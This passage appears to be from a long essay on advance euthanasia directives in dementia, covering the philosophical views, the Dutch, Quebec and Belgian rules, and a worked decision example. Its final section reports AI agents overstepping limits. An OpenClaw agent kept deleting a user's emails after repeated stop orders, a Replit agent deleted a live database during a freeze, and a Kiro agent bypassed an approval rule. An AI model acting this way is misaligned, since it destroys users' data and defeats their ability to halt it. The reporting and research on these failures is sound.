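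Some of those people may also be well informed. Hawkins (2014), in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, imagines Rupina, who refuses treatment for any potentially fatal condition if she develops Alzheimer's. Rupina knows that some patients are happy and that, because the disease progresses slowly, she may die years earlier under her directive. She just doesn't want dementia to be the last phase of her life. A surrogate can't justify overriding her directive by saying that she misunderstood what she was refusing.

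Hawkins still denies that following such a directive is good for a contented patient who no longer identifies with it. Under her non-alienness principle, something is good for a person at a given time only if it improves her experience or she values it at that time. A person can therefore benefit from something she never experiences. For example, a woman who cares about her husband's faithfulness benefits from it even if she never checks. But death would not improve Margo's experience, and she no longer holds the values that would make it welcome.

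A defender of Dworkin will bring up the sailor again, because after his death he can neither experience nor value anything. Hawkins would have to say that saving the boat after his death does not benefit him. That seems acceptable, because we may save it out of respect for him rather than for his benefit.

Her principle seriously weakens the argument from Margo's own good, and so the case for killing Margo, but it doesn't affect the argument from autonomy.

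### Wishes nobody holds any more

In *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives*, Vogelstein attacks that argument with a case much like Margo's. Jane, a proud and powerful woman, refused in advance all life-saving treatment if she had severe dementia, because she didn't want people to remember her as someone who had "withered away". Now she has severe dementia, and no trace of her old values remains. She seems happy, plays games with the nursing-home staff and gets excited about her television shows. She has an infection that antibiotics would easily cure.

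Vogelstein holds that respecting autonomy means honoring the strongest competently held desires a person has *now*. Jane has no such desires that treatment would serve or frustrate, so autonomy doesn't count for or against treating her. The decision therefore depends on her well-being, and the staff should treat her. This argument avoids a difficulty faced by those who say that Jane's happiness simply outweighs her autonomy, who must explain why doctors may override her choice for her own good when they may not do so to a competent patient.

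John Davis has defended the relevance of former desires. He thinks they seem irrelevant only because people have normally replaced them with others. Someone who once wanted to go to every Red Sox game and now stays at home has found things he would rather do. Jane has no competent desire to replace her old one, so on Davis's view the old one may still count. Wills might seem to support him, since we carry them out after the people who made them have died. Vogelstein replies that a will transfers property, and that we may honor other wishes of the dead out of respect for them as persons, without serving anyone's autonomy.

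Davis is right that ordinary changes of mind can't settle Jane's case, but showing that her abandoned desire still has authority requires a further argument. Dworkin offers one, that her decision was about her whole life. He and Vogelstein therefore disagree about what autonomy is. Vogelstein thinks it depends on the desires a person has now, while Dworkin thinks it depends on how she shapes her life over time.

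Even if Vogelstein is right, most directives keep their authority. His argument applies only when the patient has lost the desires behind her directive. It does not apply to someone who is unconscious or delirious, or whose dementia comes and goes, because she may still have those desires even though she can't express them.

### Values and choices that survive

Other critics say Dworkin underestimates what patients with dementia can still do. Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, accepts much of his reasoning but argues that they can still form critical interests. The capacity he describes combines an ability to value things with an ability to act on those values in a complicated world, and dementia may destroy only the second. Sergeant repeats Jaworska's example of a patient who couldn't name the day of the week or find her way to the bathroom, but wanted to volunteer for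 research because she believed she should "help her fellow man".

Jaworska distinguishes valuing from wanting in three ways: the person thinks she is right to value the thing, her self-worth is tied to it, and it matters to her regardless of how it makes her feel. If a patient still values things in this sense, her present interests take priority over her directive, and her surrogate should help her act on what she cares about.

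Carter suggests that Dworkin could respond by comparing dementia to a hallucinogenic drug. If such a drug made someone announce values at odds with her character, we wouldn't treat them as genuinely hers, and perhaps dementia has the same effect. The comparison is weak, though, because the drug wears off and the person can then disown what she said.

A greater difficulty for Jaworska's argument is that it may not cover Margo. The woman who wanted to help her fellow man clearly held a value. Margo may think painting is worth doing, or she may just like it, and Firlik's description fits either. Sergeant counts patients like Margo as valuing things because they regularly pursue what they enjoy, but people also do this with things they merely enjoy.

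In her Stanford entry on directives, Jaworska gives a further argument that doesn't depend on Margo's having values. A patient may have lost the complex abilities that philosophers often require of a "person" and still have a vital interest in staying alive. Jaworska argues that this interest can outweigh her earlier self's interest in her life story, because a period of senility at the end can do only limited damage to an otherwise successful life. That seems right about most lives, but someone like Rupina might object that she should be the one to judge how much damage it does to hers.

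Seana Shiffrin sets a lower threshold for respecting a patient's autonomy than Jaworska does. She thinks the ability to control one's experiences by making choices is an important part of autonomy and deserves protection as long as a person has it. On her view, a patient who still has preferences and a will of her own has present interests that can override her earlier ones. *Advance decisions in dementia* contains the related argument that patients with dementia keep some right to autonomy because of the "sense of liberty" it gives them. Dworkin's defenders can agree that these choices matter but say that choosing a paintbrush is much less important morally than deciding how to live.

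Shiffrin's view clearly supports letting Margo paint, but its implications for antibiotics are less clear. Margo has shown no sign of choosing between life and death, and if she disliked the tablets and pushed them away, her will would count against treatment. (Whether she could change her mind about the directive in this way is a separate question.) But she must be alive to choose anything, so a principle that protects her ability to choose gives others a reason to save her.

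### Is the later Margo someone else?

All this assumes that the woman who signed the directive and the woman who paints are the same person. Dworkin believes they are, but admits that if they aren't, he would have to abandon many of his conclusions. If they were different people, Margo would have been deciding that somebody else should die when she refused treatment in the directive.

Derek Parfit developed a psychological account of identity, in which a person continues to exist through links of memory, intention and character. Margo seems to have few direct links with the woman who signed the directive. Milford attributes to Dresser the view that dementia produces a new person, but in the passage he quotes, she writes only that "subscribers to this view" can argue that Margo's earlier choices lack authority over the later patient.

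It's hard to say when the earlier Margo would have stopped existing. Milford asks whether she went to bed as one person and woke up as another, or was half of each for a time. Parfit's account also allows identity to run through overlapping links. Margo today may be strongly connected to Margo yesterday, who was strongly connected to Margo the day before, and so on back to the day she signed the directive. So even if dementia left her with almost nothing in common with her earlier self, she might not become a different person until very late, if ever.

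David DeGrazia answers more directly that we are human animals. A human animal can lose the abilities that make her a person and still exist, so the directive is still about the woman who wrote it. This works only if we give up the psychological account, on which such a large change could well produce a new individual. Other writers give different reasons for treating the earlier and later Margo as the same person. Jecker, in *Advance Care Planning*, appeals to a "narrative self" that continues through the same body, roles and relationships. Milford thinks a patient remains the same person because the people who have always loved her still relate to her as that person.

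Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock propose a different answer for the case where the earlier Margo no longer exists. They think nobody else may run the later Margo's life if she is a new person, but if she is no longer a person at all, the earlier Margo has "something like a property right" over her, much as people have a say over what happens to their corpses. In *Advance directives and the personal identity problem*, Buchanan argues that neurological dementia destroys some of the preconditions for personhood, so there is no new person whose claims compete with the earlier person's wishes.

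The comparison with a corpse is unconvincing because a corpse has nothing to lose. An animal would be a closer comparison. Its owner may usually have it killed painlessly but may not be cruel to it. That suggests the quasi-property right would extend to killing Margo, which is hard to accept. The argument would also depend on whether she counts as a person, and she may well be one.

Jeff McMahan thinks Margo is the same individual for as long as her brain can support consciousness, but he argues that our special concern for our own future should weaken as our psychological connection to it does. He still upholds the directive's authority, even though the earlier Margo might seem to have less reason to care what happened to the later one. He reasons that the earlier self was rational and autonomous, and that her interests belong to the longer, more unified part of the life. He also thinks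 a patient in late dementia is "barely there at all" and has no strong interest in continuing to live. *Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* notes that his conclusion is very close to Dworkin's.

"Barely there" is hard to reconcile with the woman Firlik met. McMahan also needs to explain why the earlier Margo has so much at stake in a later life to which she is only weakly connected. He says a period of dementia can affect the meaning and value of the life before it. Byers disagrees. If a woman discovers that her husband has always led a double life, their marriage was never what she thought it was. Dementia reveals nothing of that kind, so if a life was good before dementia began, those years remain good. This is convincing about the earlier years taken by themselves, but people like Rupina care about their whole life, including how it ends.

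DeGrazia tries to restore the connection in another way. He thinks the earlier Margo has reason to care strongly about the later one if she sees the later stage as part of her own life story. Jaworska replies that rational concern for one's future can't depend on the story one chooses to tell. Otherwise, someone who wrote a stranger into her life story would have to care about the stranger as she does about herself.

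### Which of Margo's wishes are really hers?

More recent writers have asked which of Margo's wishes are authentic. Carter thinks integrity is a bad test of this. At 18, Carter sang in a band and was certain that life would be incomplete without a chance at a musical career, but Carter no longer believes this and doesn't see the change as a tragedy. If integrity means sticking to a plan, few people have it, and a white supremacist who abandoned his ideology would be losing something valuable. If it only means that we can trace how a person came to be as she is, Margo's cheerfulness is consistent with it.

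Carter instead adapts a test from the philosopher John Christman, by which a preference is authentic if the person would not deeply reject it on reflection. Margo can't reflect, so her surrogate must do so for her by imagining Margo as she is now but able to think about her situation. Because her dementia is permanent, the surrogate should not imagine her without it. Carter concludes that Margo would reject the directive rather than her contentment. The case of the delirious Jehovah's Witness is different because his delirium will pass.

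If Margo could reflect, she might side with the directive, perhaps because she would again care about the shape of her life. Carter replies that she shows no such concern now, and that it doesn't matter what she would think if she regained the ability to reflect. But Carter's test depends on what Margo would think if she could reflect, so it is inconsistent to dismiss an answer because she will never regain that ability.

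The test is more useful when a directive gives reasons. If Margo had refused resuscitation only because she didn't want to live with dementia, Carter would overrule her refusal. But if she had also written that resuscitation is violent and unlikely to work on someone frail, doctors should follow the refusal, because nothing suggests that she now minds pain any less. Carter says much the same about invasive cancer treatment.

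Karin Jongsma defends the patient's earlier values. She points out that patients with dementia do not choose what they forget. An athlete who can no longer run after an accident may decide to care about other things, but a patient who forgets her values has lost them without deciding anything. Jongsma therefore thinks the values that remain should not take priority over the directive.

Sergeant replies that we pick up most of our values from parents, school and chance, and people respect those values anyway. Sergeant's example is Carl, who cared for his grandmother through her dementia and later refused, in advance, life-extending care if he ever stopped recognizing his family. A car crash destroys his memory of her illness, and he tells his doctor that recognizing relatives should no longer affect his care. The doctor should listen to him, even though he didn't choose the change.

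This shows that an unchosen change can count. But Carl still has decision-making capacity after the crash, and that may be why his doctor should listen. In another version, Carl gets Alzheimer's and says life is simpler now but he has learned to enjoy what is left. Margo may no longer be able to say anything so clear about her life. For patients whose values nobody can interpret anymore, Sergeant would follow a directive only if it fits their present interests, so Margo would still get her antibiotics.

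### What the views imply for Margo

Margo's contentment is a strong reason to give her antibiotics, and it should probably outweigh her directive if she signed a general form out of fear of a miserable old age. Her contentment is less clearly decisive if she was as well informed as Rupina and refused antibiotics specifically, because then her refusal can't be explained as a mistake. The case for giving her a lethal drug is much weaker, since it requires death to be good for a woman who is enjoying her life.

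Most of these writers discuss refusals of treatment, so several of the answers about a lethal drug are inferences from their principles.

| View | Withhold antibiotics as the directive asks? | Give a lethal drug as the directive asks? |
|---|---|---|
| Dworkin | Yes: her autonomy and critical interests both favor it | Yes, for the same reasons |
| Dresser | No, while she can enjoy and participate in her life | No, for the same reason |
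| Hawkins | It would not be good for her, though autonomy might still favor it | It would not be good for her, so the main justification fails |
| Vogelstein | No: autonomy gives no guidance, so her well-being decides | No, for the same reason |
| Jaworska | No, if she still values things; even if she doesn't, her interest in survival may prevail | No, on the same grounds |
| Shiffrin | Probably not, while she can exercise her will | No: it would end her ability to choose |
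| The later Margo is a different person | No: nobody can refuse treatment for another person in this way | No: nobody can authorize the killing of another person |
| Buchanan and Brock, if the earlier Margo no longer exists | Only if the later Margo is not a person | Only if she is not a person and the quasi-property right extends to killing |
| McMahan | Yes: the earlier self's interests prevail | Probably, if she has only a weak interest in living |
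| DeGrazia | Yes, if it fits the life story she identified with | Unclear: the appeal to her life story does not rule it out |
| Carter | No, if her only reason was to avoid living with dementia | No, if that was her only reason |
| Jongsma | Yes: losing her old values does not cancel the directive | Unclear: her distinction does not settle whether killing is permissible |
| Sergeant | No: her present values or interests favor treatment | No, for the same reason |

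## What does behavior show once capacity is lost?

Dworkin could rely on Firlik's description of Margo as happy, but carers often have to interpret a patient's behavior themselves, sometimes within seconds. When Mrs Cornel sat up during the injection, she might have been objecting to being killed or only to the needle, or she might not have been conscious of anything.

### Four readings

The interpretation with the largest consequences is that the patient is revoking her directive. If she is, no request remains to carry out, and her carers must stop for good rather than try again when she is calmer. But revoking a request takes some understanding of what one requested. If a woman has forgotten her directive and doesn't know that the syringe will kill her, it is hard to interpret her pushing the syringe away as withdrawing her request.

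A patient's behavior may instead show that the condition set in her directive has not been met. Suppose she asked for euthanasia once she no longer recognized her children, and she now greets her son by name. Her greeting is evidence that she still recognizes him, whether or not she remembers the directive. The Dutch Supreme Court told doctors to use contrary behavior in this way. The directive stays valid, so carers should wait and reassess her later.

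Behavior can also reveal distress, or a present interest such as hunger, that matters regardless of what the directive says. Usually this affects how carers act rather than whether they act. They can find out what is frightening the patient, give a drug another way, or fetch someone she trusts. Sometimes it also affects whether they act. If a doctor could carry out a directive only by having people hold down a terrified woman, he could reasonably refuse without claiming that she had changed her mind.

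The behavior may also be a reflex that shows nothing about what the patient wants, which is what Nora Harris's husband thought about her open mouth. If so, carers may carry on. This reading is the most convenient one for anyone who wants to continue, so it needs better support than the impression of the person giving the injection. Arends took Mrs Cornel's movement for a reflex, and Wijsbek and Nys report that an anesthetist later agreed, but by then it was too late to act on a different opinion.

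More than one interpretation of a patient's behavior can be correct, so ruling out one doesn't rule out the others. A patient who lacks capacity may well be unable to revoke a directive, as Arends assumed, but that doesn't make the patient's fear irrelevant.

The same caution applies when a patient seems to go along with her directive. Vulliermet and Kenis discuss the film *Still Alice*, in which a linguistics professor with early-onset Alzheimer's records a video telling her future self to take a fatal dose of sleeping pills. Much later she finds the video and starts to follow the instructions without understanding what they are for. Her caregiver then arrives, and she forgets what she was doing and never takes the pills. If a patient can't revoke a directive by pushing away a syringe she doesn't understand, the professor's reaching for the pills doesn't confirm her earlier wish either.

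A sudden change in behavior may also come from a passing illness. Delirium is an abrupt disturbance of attention and awareness that can last for hours, days or much longer. *Navigating Dementia and Delirium* (Rutenkröger, 2025) cites research in which about a third of older patients hospitalized with pneumonia had at least one symptom of delirium. So if a placid patient suddenly starts hitting the staff, the cause may be an infection rather than a change in what the patient wants. Carers can check for an infection and, if nothing is urgent, wait before deciding what the behavior means.

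Rutenkröger uses delirium to defend Margo's directive. Suppose doctors treat her pneumonia because she is happy, and she becomes delirious. The happiness that justified the treatment is then gone, and nobody knows whether it will return. Rutenkröger concludes that when doctors can't predict how a patient's life will go after treatment, her earlier values should decide. But the same uncertainty also counts against following the directive, since Margo might be painting again within a fortnight. The example better shows that a carer's impression of a patient as miserable or content can quickly become outdated.

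### Forgetting and revoking

Whether a patient can still revoke her directive depends partly on what it takes to change one's mind. The philosopher Emily Walsh starts from L. A. Paul's idea of a transformative experience, which changes how the person who has it will judge it. Paul's example is becoming a parent. Someone deciding whether to have a child has no access to the point of view she will have afterwards, when she may care about quite different things.

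Walsh argues that dementia is transformative in this sense. People who can't imagine a worthwhile life spent watching the *Teletubbies*, a television show for toddlers, may enjoy it once they have dementia. If so, they wrote their directives with poor information. Doctors call a milder version of this problem response shift. For example, people who dreaded life in a wheelchair often come to judge their lives by different standards and find them better than they expected.

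Vulliermet and Kenis give another reason to distrust the forecasts. Popular accounts of dementia dwell on its most severe forms and describe it as a monster or the people who have it as vegetables. Someone writing a directive has to rely on the accounts available to her, and if those are too bleak, her directive will reflect that.

Wijsbek and Nys agree that some people with dementia are happy and that anyone writing a directive should know this. But many are not, and Wijsbek and Nys think it reasonable to plan for what is most likely. They cite a study that found annoyance, anger, hurt and sadness among patients, but it was about early-stage Alzheimer's, so it is weak evidence about the late stage that most directives concern. Their better evidence is Mrs Cornel, who had seen her mother's decline and accurately predicted her own misery.

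Wijsbek and Nys also think people can learn something about a transformative experience without having had it. People can ask parents what parenthood is like, and they can talk to a grandparent with mild dementia or read novels about the disease. Paul would answer that this still doesn't tell you what it will be like for *you*. Wijsbek and Nys accept that, but think people know more than Paul supposes. This seems right about early dementia. In late dementia, they say, we can infer how patients feel from their behavior, but people disagree about that inference.

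The strongest reply to Walsh comes from the Dutch philosopher Govert den Hartogh, whom Wijsbek and Nys quote. He objects to dementia even if he would be happy living with it. Being happy with the *Teletubbies* would not lessen the horror for him; "it would rather be its culmination." Telling him that dementia is often pleasant gives him no reason to rewrite his directive, because he never assumed it would be unpleasant.

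Den Hartogh also denies that a patient with severe dementia can revoke the values behind her directive. He compares her with the biblical Saul, who persecuted Christians until he was converted and became Paul. Nobody should consult Saul's values to decide what is good for Paul, because they have been revoked. The patient has had no such conversion. Her values have "only disappeared beyond the horizon", so they still apply to her life even though she can no longer apply them herself. Wijsbek and Nys refine the comparison slightly, arguing that Saul's values no longer count because Paul himself revoked them, not because he woke up with new ones.

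For the same reason, they think the wheelchair is a bad comparison. Someone with severe dementia can't take stock of her new life and revise her standards, as a person in a wheelchair does. According to the ethicist Berghmans, when she would be most likely to change her mind, she doesn't have enough mind left to change.

This argument is convincing about revocation in severe dementia, but less so as an answer to everything called a response shift. A woman can stop minding something without reconsidering it, and if she no longer suffers from a condition she expected to find unbearable, her forecast was wrong, whether or not she can notice. That error matters a great deal for a directive based on the forecast, but not for den Hartogh's own, which has a different basis. People writing directives should therefore say whether theirs depends on such a forecast, perhaps with a sentence such as "I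 want this even if I seem happy" if it doesn't.

The argument also weakens in moderate dementia. Sergeant points out that understanding, control over one's choices and the ability to plan all come in degrees, so a patient can keep partial autonomy after an assessor has found that she lacks capacity. If she says, "I know what I wrote, but I like it here," she comes much closer to revoking her directive than a patient who pushes away a syringe. Jongsma and her colleagues would count her remark as a wish, meaning a desire of the moment, rather than a preference grounded in values developed over time. Asking her again on other days is one way to test this, because a remark she repeats for weeks, to different people and in different moods, is hard to dismiss as a desire of the moment.

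In the Belgian debate on the same question, INTERDEM's *Changing the law on euthanasia to include dementia, or not?* describes a lifelong vegetarian with dementia who now asks for a steak with pepper sauce. Many people would give it to her despite her past values. They could do so because she wants the steak and would enjoy it, without believing that she has revoked her vegetarianism, which she may have forgotten. The example therefore doesn't refute den Hartogh, but it does suggest that a forgotten value can remain hers and still be outweighed by a present pleasure, at least when the decision is only about a meal.

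### Where the directive and the suffering agreed

Wijsbek and Nys defend the Supreme Court's decision in Mrs Cornel's case, though they admit that it conflicts with their intuitions. They write that killing a conscious person who doesn't know what is about to happen "smacks of murder". They resolve this conflict by pointing out that respect for her earlier decision and concern for her present welfare, which people usually set against each other, both favored what Arends did. Mrs Cornel had requested euthanasia in her directive for the situation she was now in, and she was suffering unbearably in it.

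They acknowledge that the defense stops there. If Mrs Cornel had been as content as Margo, the two considerations would have conflicted, and they say that a doctor would then face a painful dilemma. They offer some guidance by treating killing and letting die differently, unlike Dworkin. In their view, a doctor violates a contented patient's autonomy by giving her treatment she refused in advance, but not by declining to give her a lethal drug.

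They count Mrs Cornel's crying, her rages and her banging on doors as evidence of suffering, but set aside her "not now" as meaningless. This may seem selective, but there is some reason for it. A person can cry from misery without understanding her situation, but she can't decline euthanasia without knowing roughly what it is. By the same standard, her saying twenty times a day that she wanted to die can count only as a sign of distress. They accept this, writing that whatever she said, she did not understand what euthanasia meant.

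A more serious problem is their claim that pleasant experiences give a person a reason to go on living only if she has made them part of what she values in life. They need this claim to explain why doctors should let a contented patient die of a treatable infection. Taken generally, it implies that a happy baby has no interest of its own in surviving, which few people will accept. Without the claim, they could still defend the ruling on Mrs Cornel because her suffering would be enough to support it, but they would find it much harder to say what to do with Margo.

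### How doctors respond to resistance

Nele Van Den Noortgate, a geriatrician at Ghent University Hospital, told a newspaper that surveys show 80 percent of doctors would not want to perform euthanasia on a patient with advanced dementia who seemed to refuse it. The Brussels Times' *Belgian Christian Democrats ignite debate on euthenasia in advanced dementia cases* reports her remarks. This is consistent with the 2017 advertisement that 220 Dutch doctors signed.

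The 80 percent figure measures doctors' willingness, however, not what they think the behavior means. A doctor could be fairly sure that his patient is not revoking her directive and still be unwilling to inject her while she is pulling her arm away. The figure helps predict what will happen to a directive, but it doesn't show that the other 20 percent misread their patients.

Evidence about the patients is mixed. Sergeant cites work by Smebye and colleagues, mainly to show what people with moderate dementia can do. In that work, many people with reduced cognitive abilities could clarify their values by talking with their caregivers, and then take some part in decisions. Rutenkröger cites research showing that quality of life falls drastically as Alzheimer's progresses, and infers that Margo is an unusual patient. Both findings can be true, and together they suggest that what a patient says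 is a better guide to her values in moderate dementia than in severe dementia, when carers are more often watching for signs of suffering. Neither finding helps much with an individual patient at a given time.

The Dutch records can't supply the missing numbers either. Doctors report only the euthanasia they have carried out, so the records leave out the most informative cases, namely any in which a doctor stopped because the patient resisted.

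### Quebec's rule

Since October 2024, people in Quebec have been able to request "medical aid in dying" in advance, so that a doctor or specialized nurse practitioner can give them lethal drugs after they lose capacity. The rules, in *An Act to amend the Act respecting end-of-life care* (Gazette officielle du Québec, 2023), address resistance much more directly than the Dutch statute does.

A person can make such a request only after she has a serious and incurable illness that leads to incapacity. With a professional's help, she describes in detail the clinical signs that should later count as her consent. The signs must be medically recognized as part of her illness, and a professional must be able to observe them. The professional must also warn her that showing these signs will not be enough. Two professionals must later agree that she shows them repeatedly and appears to be suffering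 unbearably.

If she then refuses, whatever her state of mind, the professional may not disregard her refusal "in any manner". Under the Act, if she shows behavior that comes from her illness, such as resisting care, the professional must also "rule out the possibility" that she is refusing medical aid in dying, and record both the behavior and the conclusion in writing. So if a patient resists every wash and change of clothes, the professional may conclude that resisting the needle is not a refusal of medical aid in dying. But the professional has to establish this beforehand, and if doubt remains, the procedure can't go ahead.

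Under Quebec's statute, a patient needs capacity, a form and a professional's help to formally withdraw an advance request. She can refuse what she requested without any of these, even after losing capacity, and her refusal has the same effect because the professional must then have the request removed from the official register. If the professional turns her down for any other reason, for example because she isn't suffering enough yet, the request remains valid and someone can assess her again.

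Mrs Cornel would probably not have received euthanasia under these rules. She told Arends several times that she did not want to die, and a professional in Quebec would have struggled to rule out that this was a refusal. Nobody told Mrs Cornel anything, whereas the Act requires the professional to tell the patient what the examination concluded, with no exception for patients who are unlikely to understand. It is less clear whether a doctor in Quebec could hide a sedative in her coffee, since the passage on refusals doesn't mention sedation. But a doctor who did so because he expected her to refuse would find it hard to argue that he had not disregarded her refusal in some manner.

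The drawback is that a refusal is final. If a patient says no on one bad afternoon, her request no longer counts, and she can never make another because she lacks capacity. Den Hartogh would say that she never changed her mind. Her protection is that a professional can judge that a particular "no" comes from the illness, but careful professionals may hesitate to do so.

In Quebec, a professional who doesn't go ahead with medical aid in dying because the patient refused must notify the province's end-of-life commission within 30 days. The commission should therefore be able to count these cases, which the Dutch system misses.

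### Belgium's draft

In Belgium, a written request for euthanasia takes effect only if the person who wrote it is irreversibly unconscious, according to Belga News Agency's *Committee advises to make euthanasia possible for people with advanced dementia*. People with dementia must therefore request it while they still have capacity. Lode Deconinck, who had young-onset dementia, died by euthanasia although he would have liked to live longer, and 39,706 people then signed a petition to widen the law. De Standaard's *In het debat over euthanasie bij dementie zijn morele complexiteit, professionele zorgvuldigheid* (2026), an appeal by academics for a serious debate, quotes the governing coalition's agreement, which commits the parties to work toward extending directives to dementia.

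Over the summer of 2026, the justice minister, Annelies Verlinden, prepared a first legal text and sent it to the health minister. The Brussels Times described it on October 1. Under the text, a person could write, for example, that she would want euthanasia once she no longer recognized her children. She would also have to go through a care plan with doctors and relatives. If she later said that she did not want euthanasia, or showed signs of resisting it, doctors would not proceed on the basis of her directive, even if she had reached the stage she described and her family was sure she wanted it. The doctors would discuss the case again with other specialists.

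By this account, Belgian doctors would stop as readily as doctors in Quebec, and perhaps more so, because "signs of resisting" could include a movement that a professional in Quebec might attribute to the illness. But stopping would lead to another discussion and would not by itself cancel the request. That combination seems better, because stopping for a doubtful sign is easier to justify if it is not final.

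The coalition parties disagree about the rule, so it may change. Verlinden's party, the Christian Democrats, wants the patient's later behavior to count, and its president said that no doctor would want to perform euthanasia on someone who appeared to be refusing it. The health minister's party, the social democratic Vooruit, wants people who write a directive to be confident that doctors will follow it. Any rule that gives weight to resistance will reduce that confidence somewhat, because nobody can promise in advance how she will behave.

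### An invented example with numbers

A doctor who can't tell what a movement means still has to decide whether to stop. The following example and its numbers are invented. A patient with severe dementia has a clear directive asking for euthanasia. Before the doctor begins, he thinks there is a 10 percent chance that she objects to dying. As he starts the injection, she pulls away. He believes 80 percent of patients who object would pull away, but so would 40 percent of those who don't object, from fright or by reflex.

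Imagine 1,000 such patients:

- 100 object, and 80 of them pull away.
- 900 do not object, and 360 of them pull away.
- Of the 440 who pull away, 80 object, which is about 18 percent.

So the movement nearly doubles the chance that she objects, but she probably doesn't. Whether the doctor should stop depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let *D* be the cost of wrongly halting, which leaves a suffering patient without the death she asked for. Let *W* be the cost of wrongly proceeding, which kills someone who objects. If *p* is the chance that she objects, the expected cost of proceeding is *pW* and the expected cost of halting is (1 − *p*)*D*. He should stop when the first is larger, which happens when

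*p* > *D* / (*D* + *W*).

If wrongly proceeding is 100 times as bad as wrongly halting, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1 percent, and he should stop. If it is only 3 times as bad, the threshold is 25 percent, and he should carry on. The threshold is 18 percent when the ratio is about 4.5, so two doctors who agree on every fact about this patient would still do opposite things if one put the ratio above that and the other put it below.

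The movement itself matters less than one might expect. With a ratio of 100, the doctor should never have picked up the syringe, because the initial 10 percent was already far above his threshold. Anyone who puts the ratio above 9 is in that position. With a ratio below 4.5, he should carry on despite the movement. Only between 4.5 and 9 was he right to begin and also right to stop when she pulled away. (This leaves out the possibility of starting the injection just to see how she reacts.)

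Better evidence would change this. Suppose 30 percent of objecting patients would say "stop, don't", but only 1 percent of the others would. Among 100 objectors and 900 others, 30 objectors and 9 others would say it, so if she says it, the chance that she objects rises to 77 percent. But a heavily sedated patient hardly moves whether she objects or not, so the doctor can learn almost nothing from her stillness.

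The same calculation applies to the legal rules. A professional in Quebec would have to get *p* close to zero to "rule out the possibility" of a refusal, so the legislators must have thought *W* was far larger than *D*. But they also increased *D* by making a refusal final, since a patient whose doctor halts by mistake gets no second chance. *D* would be smaller under the Belgian draft, because the doctors could return to the case.

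The 80 percent is the weakest number in the example. To estimate it, researchers would have to observe patients known to object, and nobody can identify those patients without relying on their behavior. "Objects" is also vague. If it means only that she dislikes the needle, far more than 10 percent of patients object, but overriding them is a much smaller wrong.

Dworkin would reject the question because he thinks her earlier decision would remain in force even if she were certainly objecting. He would therefore set *W* at zero, apart from any fright she feels in her last minutes. The threshold would then be 100 percent, which no evidence about her behavior could exceed. Jaworska could accept the question for a patient who still values things, but she would want the doctor to ask what the patient cares about before asking what her arm movement meant.

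## Do AI agents stop when the person who instructed them objects?

The doctor in the invented example knows that his patient pulled away and has to decide what it means. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for a person by taking actions such as sending messages or making bookings. It may fail before reaching the doctor's question, by carrying on after the person tells it to stop. This happened in February 2026 to a user who works on AI safety.

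### How an agent holds an instruction

Most current agents run on a language model, which reads text and produces more text. Before each action, the model reads a running record of the user's request, the agent's earlier actions and whatever it has come across since, such as emails or web pages. It then produces the next step, such as a command to delete a message, and other software carries it out. In the simplest setup, the user's instruction is just a few lines in this record.

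The record has a maximum length. When a long task fills it, the software may replace the older parts with a summary, a step known as compaction. Any summary leaves things out, and a condition such as "ask me first" is only a few words among thousands of lines of email. If the summary omits it, the model continues with the request as if there were no condition.

An AI agent receives a later objection as more text. The model may act on the objection or misread it, or may not receive it in time if the software holds new messages until the agent finishes what it is doing. A separate stop control, such as ending the program, works whatever the text contains. Permissions also limit what the agent can do, so one that can only read an inbox can't delete anything from it.

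*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between a prohibition typed into a prompt, which is a request the agent weighs against others, and a real boundary, which it can't cross. In one of its examples, a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a business's live database during an explicit freeze on changes. Real boundaries can also have gaps. Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's access rights, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve such changes.

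### The OpenClaw incident

Summer Yue works on safety and alignment in Meta's superintelligence team. She was running OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a Mac mini at home and messaging it from her phone. She had tried it on a test inbox for weeks before she gave it her real one (Goldman, 2026, *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*). She told it to suggest what it would archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026).

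The agent started deleting emails anyway. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked it what was going on. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 she told it to stop and not do anything, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". It kept issuing commands, including one labeled a "nuclear option" that would trash everything from before February 15 not on a keep list. Yue couldn't stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and shut it down there.

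Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman reports that the agent deleted Yue's entire inbox, Wang and colleagues put the loss at more than 200 emails, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them. Goldman probably overstates the loss, because the commands in Yue's screenshot spared recent mail and the keep list.

Yue said her real inbox was so big that it triggered compaction, and that the agent lost her original instruction in the process. She called trusting the agent after the test a "rookie mistake". The lost instruction explains why the agent started deleting emails, but not why it continued. She sent her objections after the deleting had started, so the compaction that removed her first instruction can't also have removed them. The software may have held her messages back, or the model may have received them and kept producing commands.

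Either way, the agent malfunctioned. It did not have to judge which of Yue's wishes counted, because her first instruction and her later messages agreed that it should not be deleting anything. Arends, by contrast, heard what Mrs Cornel said and decided that it did not count. To match the Dutch case, Yue would have had to tell the agent in advance to clear out her inbox no matter what she said later, and then type "stop".

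### When users change a request midway

People often object to what agents do. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which software developers worked with coding agents. The developers interrupted the agent in 4.5 percent of turns and pushed back in some other way, such as correcting it, in 45.7 percent. Few were changing their minds about what they wanted, since they redirected the goal partway through in 8 percent of sessions or fewer, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote.

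In April 2026, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested what agents do when the request itself changes. They started from 165 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop, a map and a discussion forum, and had a language model rewrite each task in three ways:

- **Addition:** the first request leaves out a detail, and the user supplies it later.
- **Revision:** the first request contains a mistake, and the user corrects it.
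- **Retraction:** the first request contains an extra condition, and the user drops it.

The researchers first let the agent work through the faulty request to see how many steps it took. They then replayed that run, inserted the user's message 60 percent of the way through, and let the agent continue. A run succeeded if the agent completed the task as finally specified. For comparison, they scored runs without the message against the same final request.

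They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.1, Mistral Large 3 and a Qwen3 model. Opus did best and Mistral worst. Their successes out of 165 were:

| Change | Opus, with the message | Opus, without it | Mistral, with the message | Mistral, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 91 | 22 | 36 | 14 |
| Revision | 89 | 4 | 29 | 4 |
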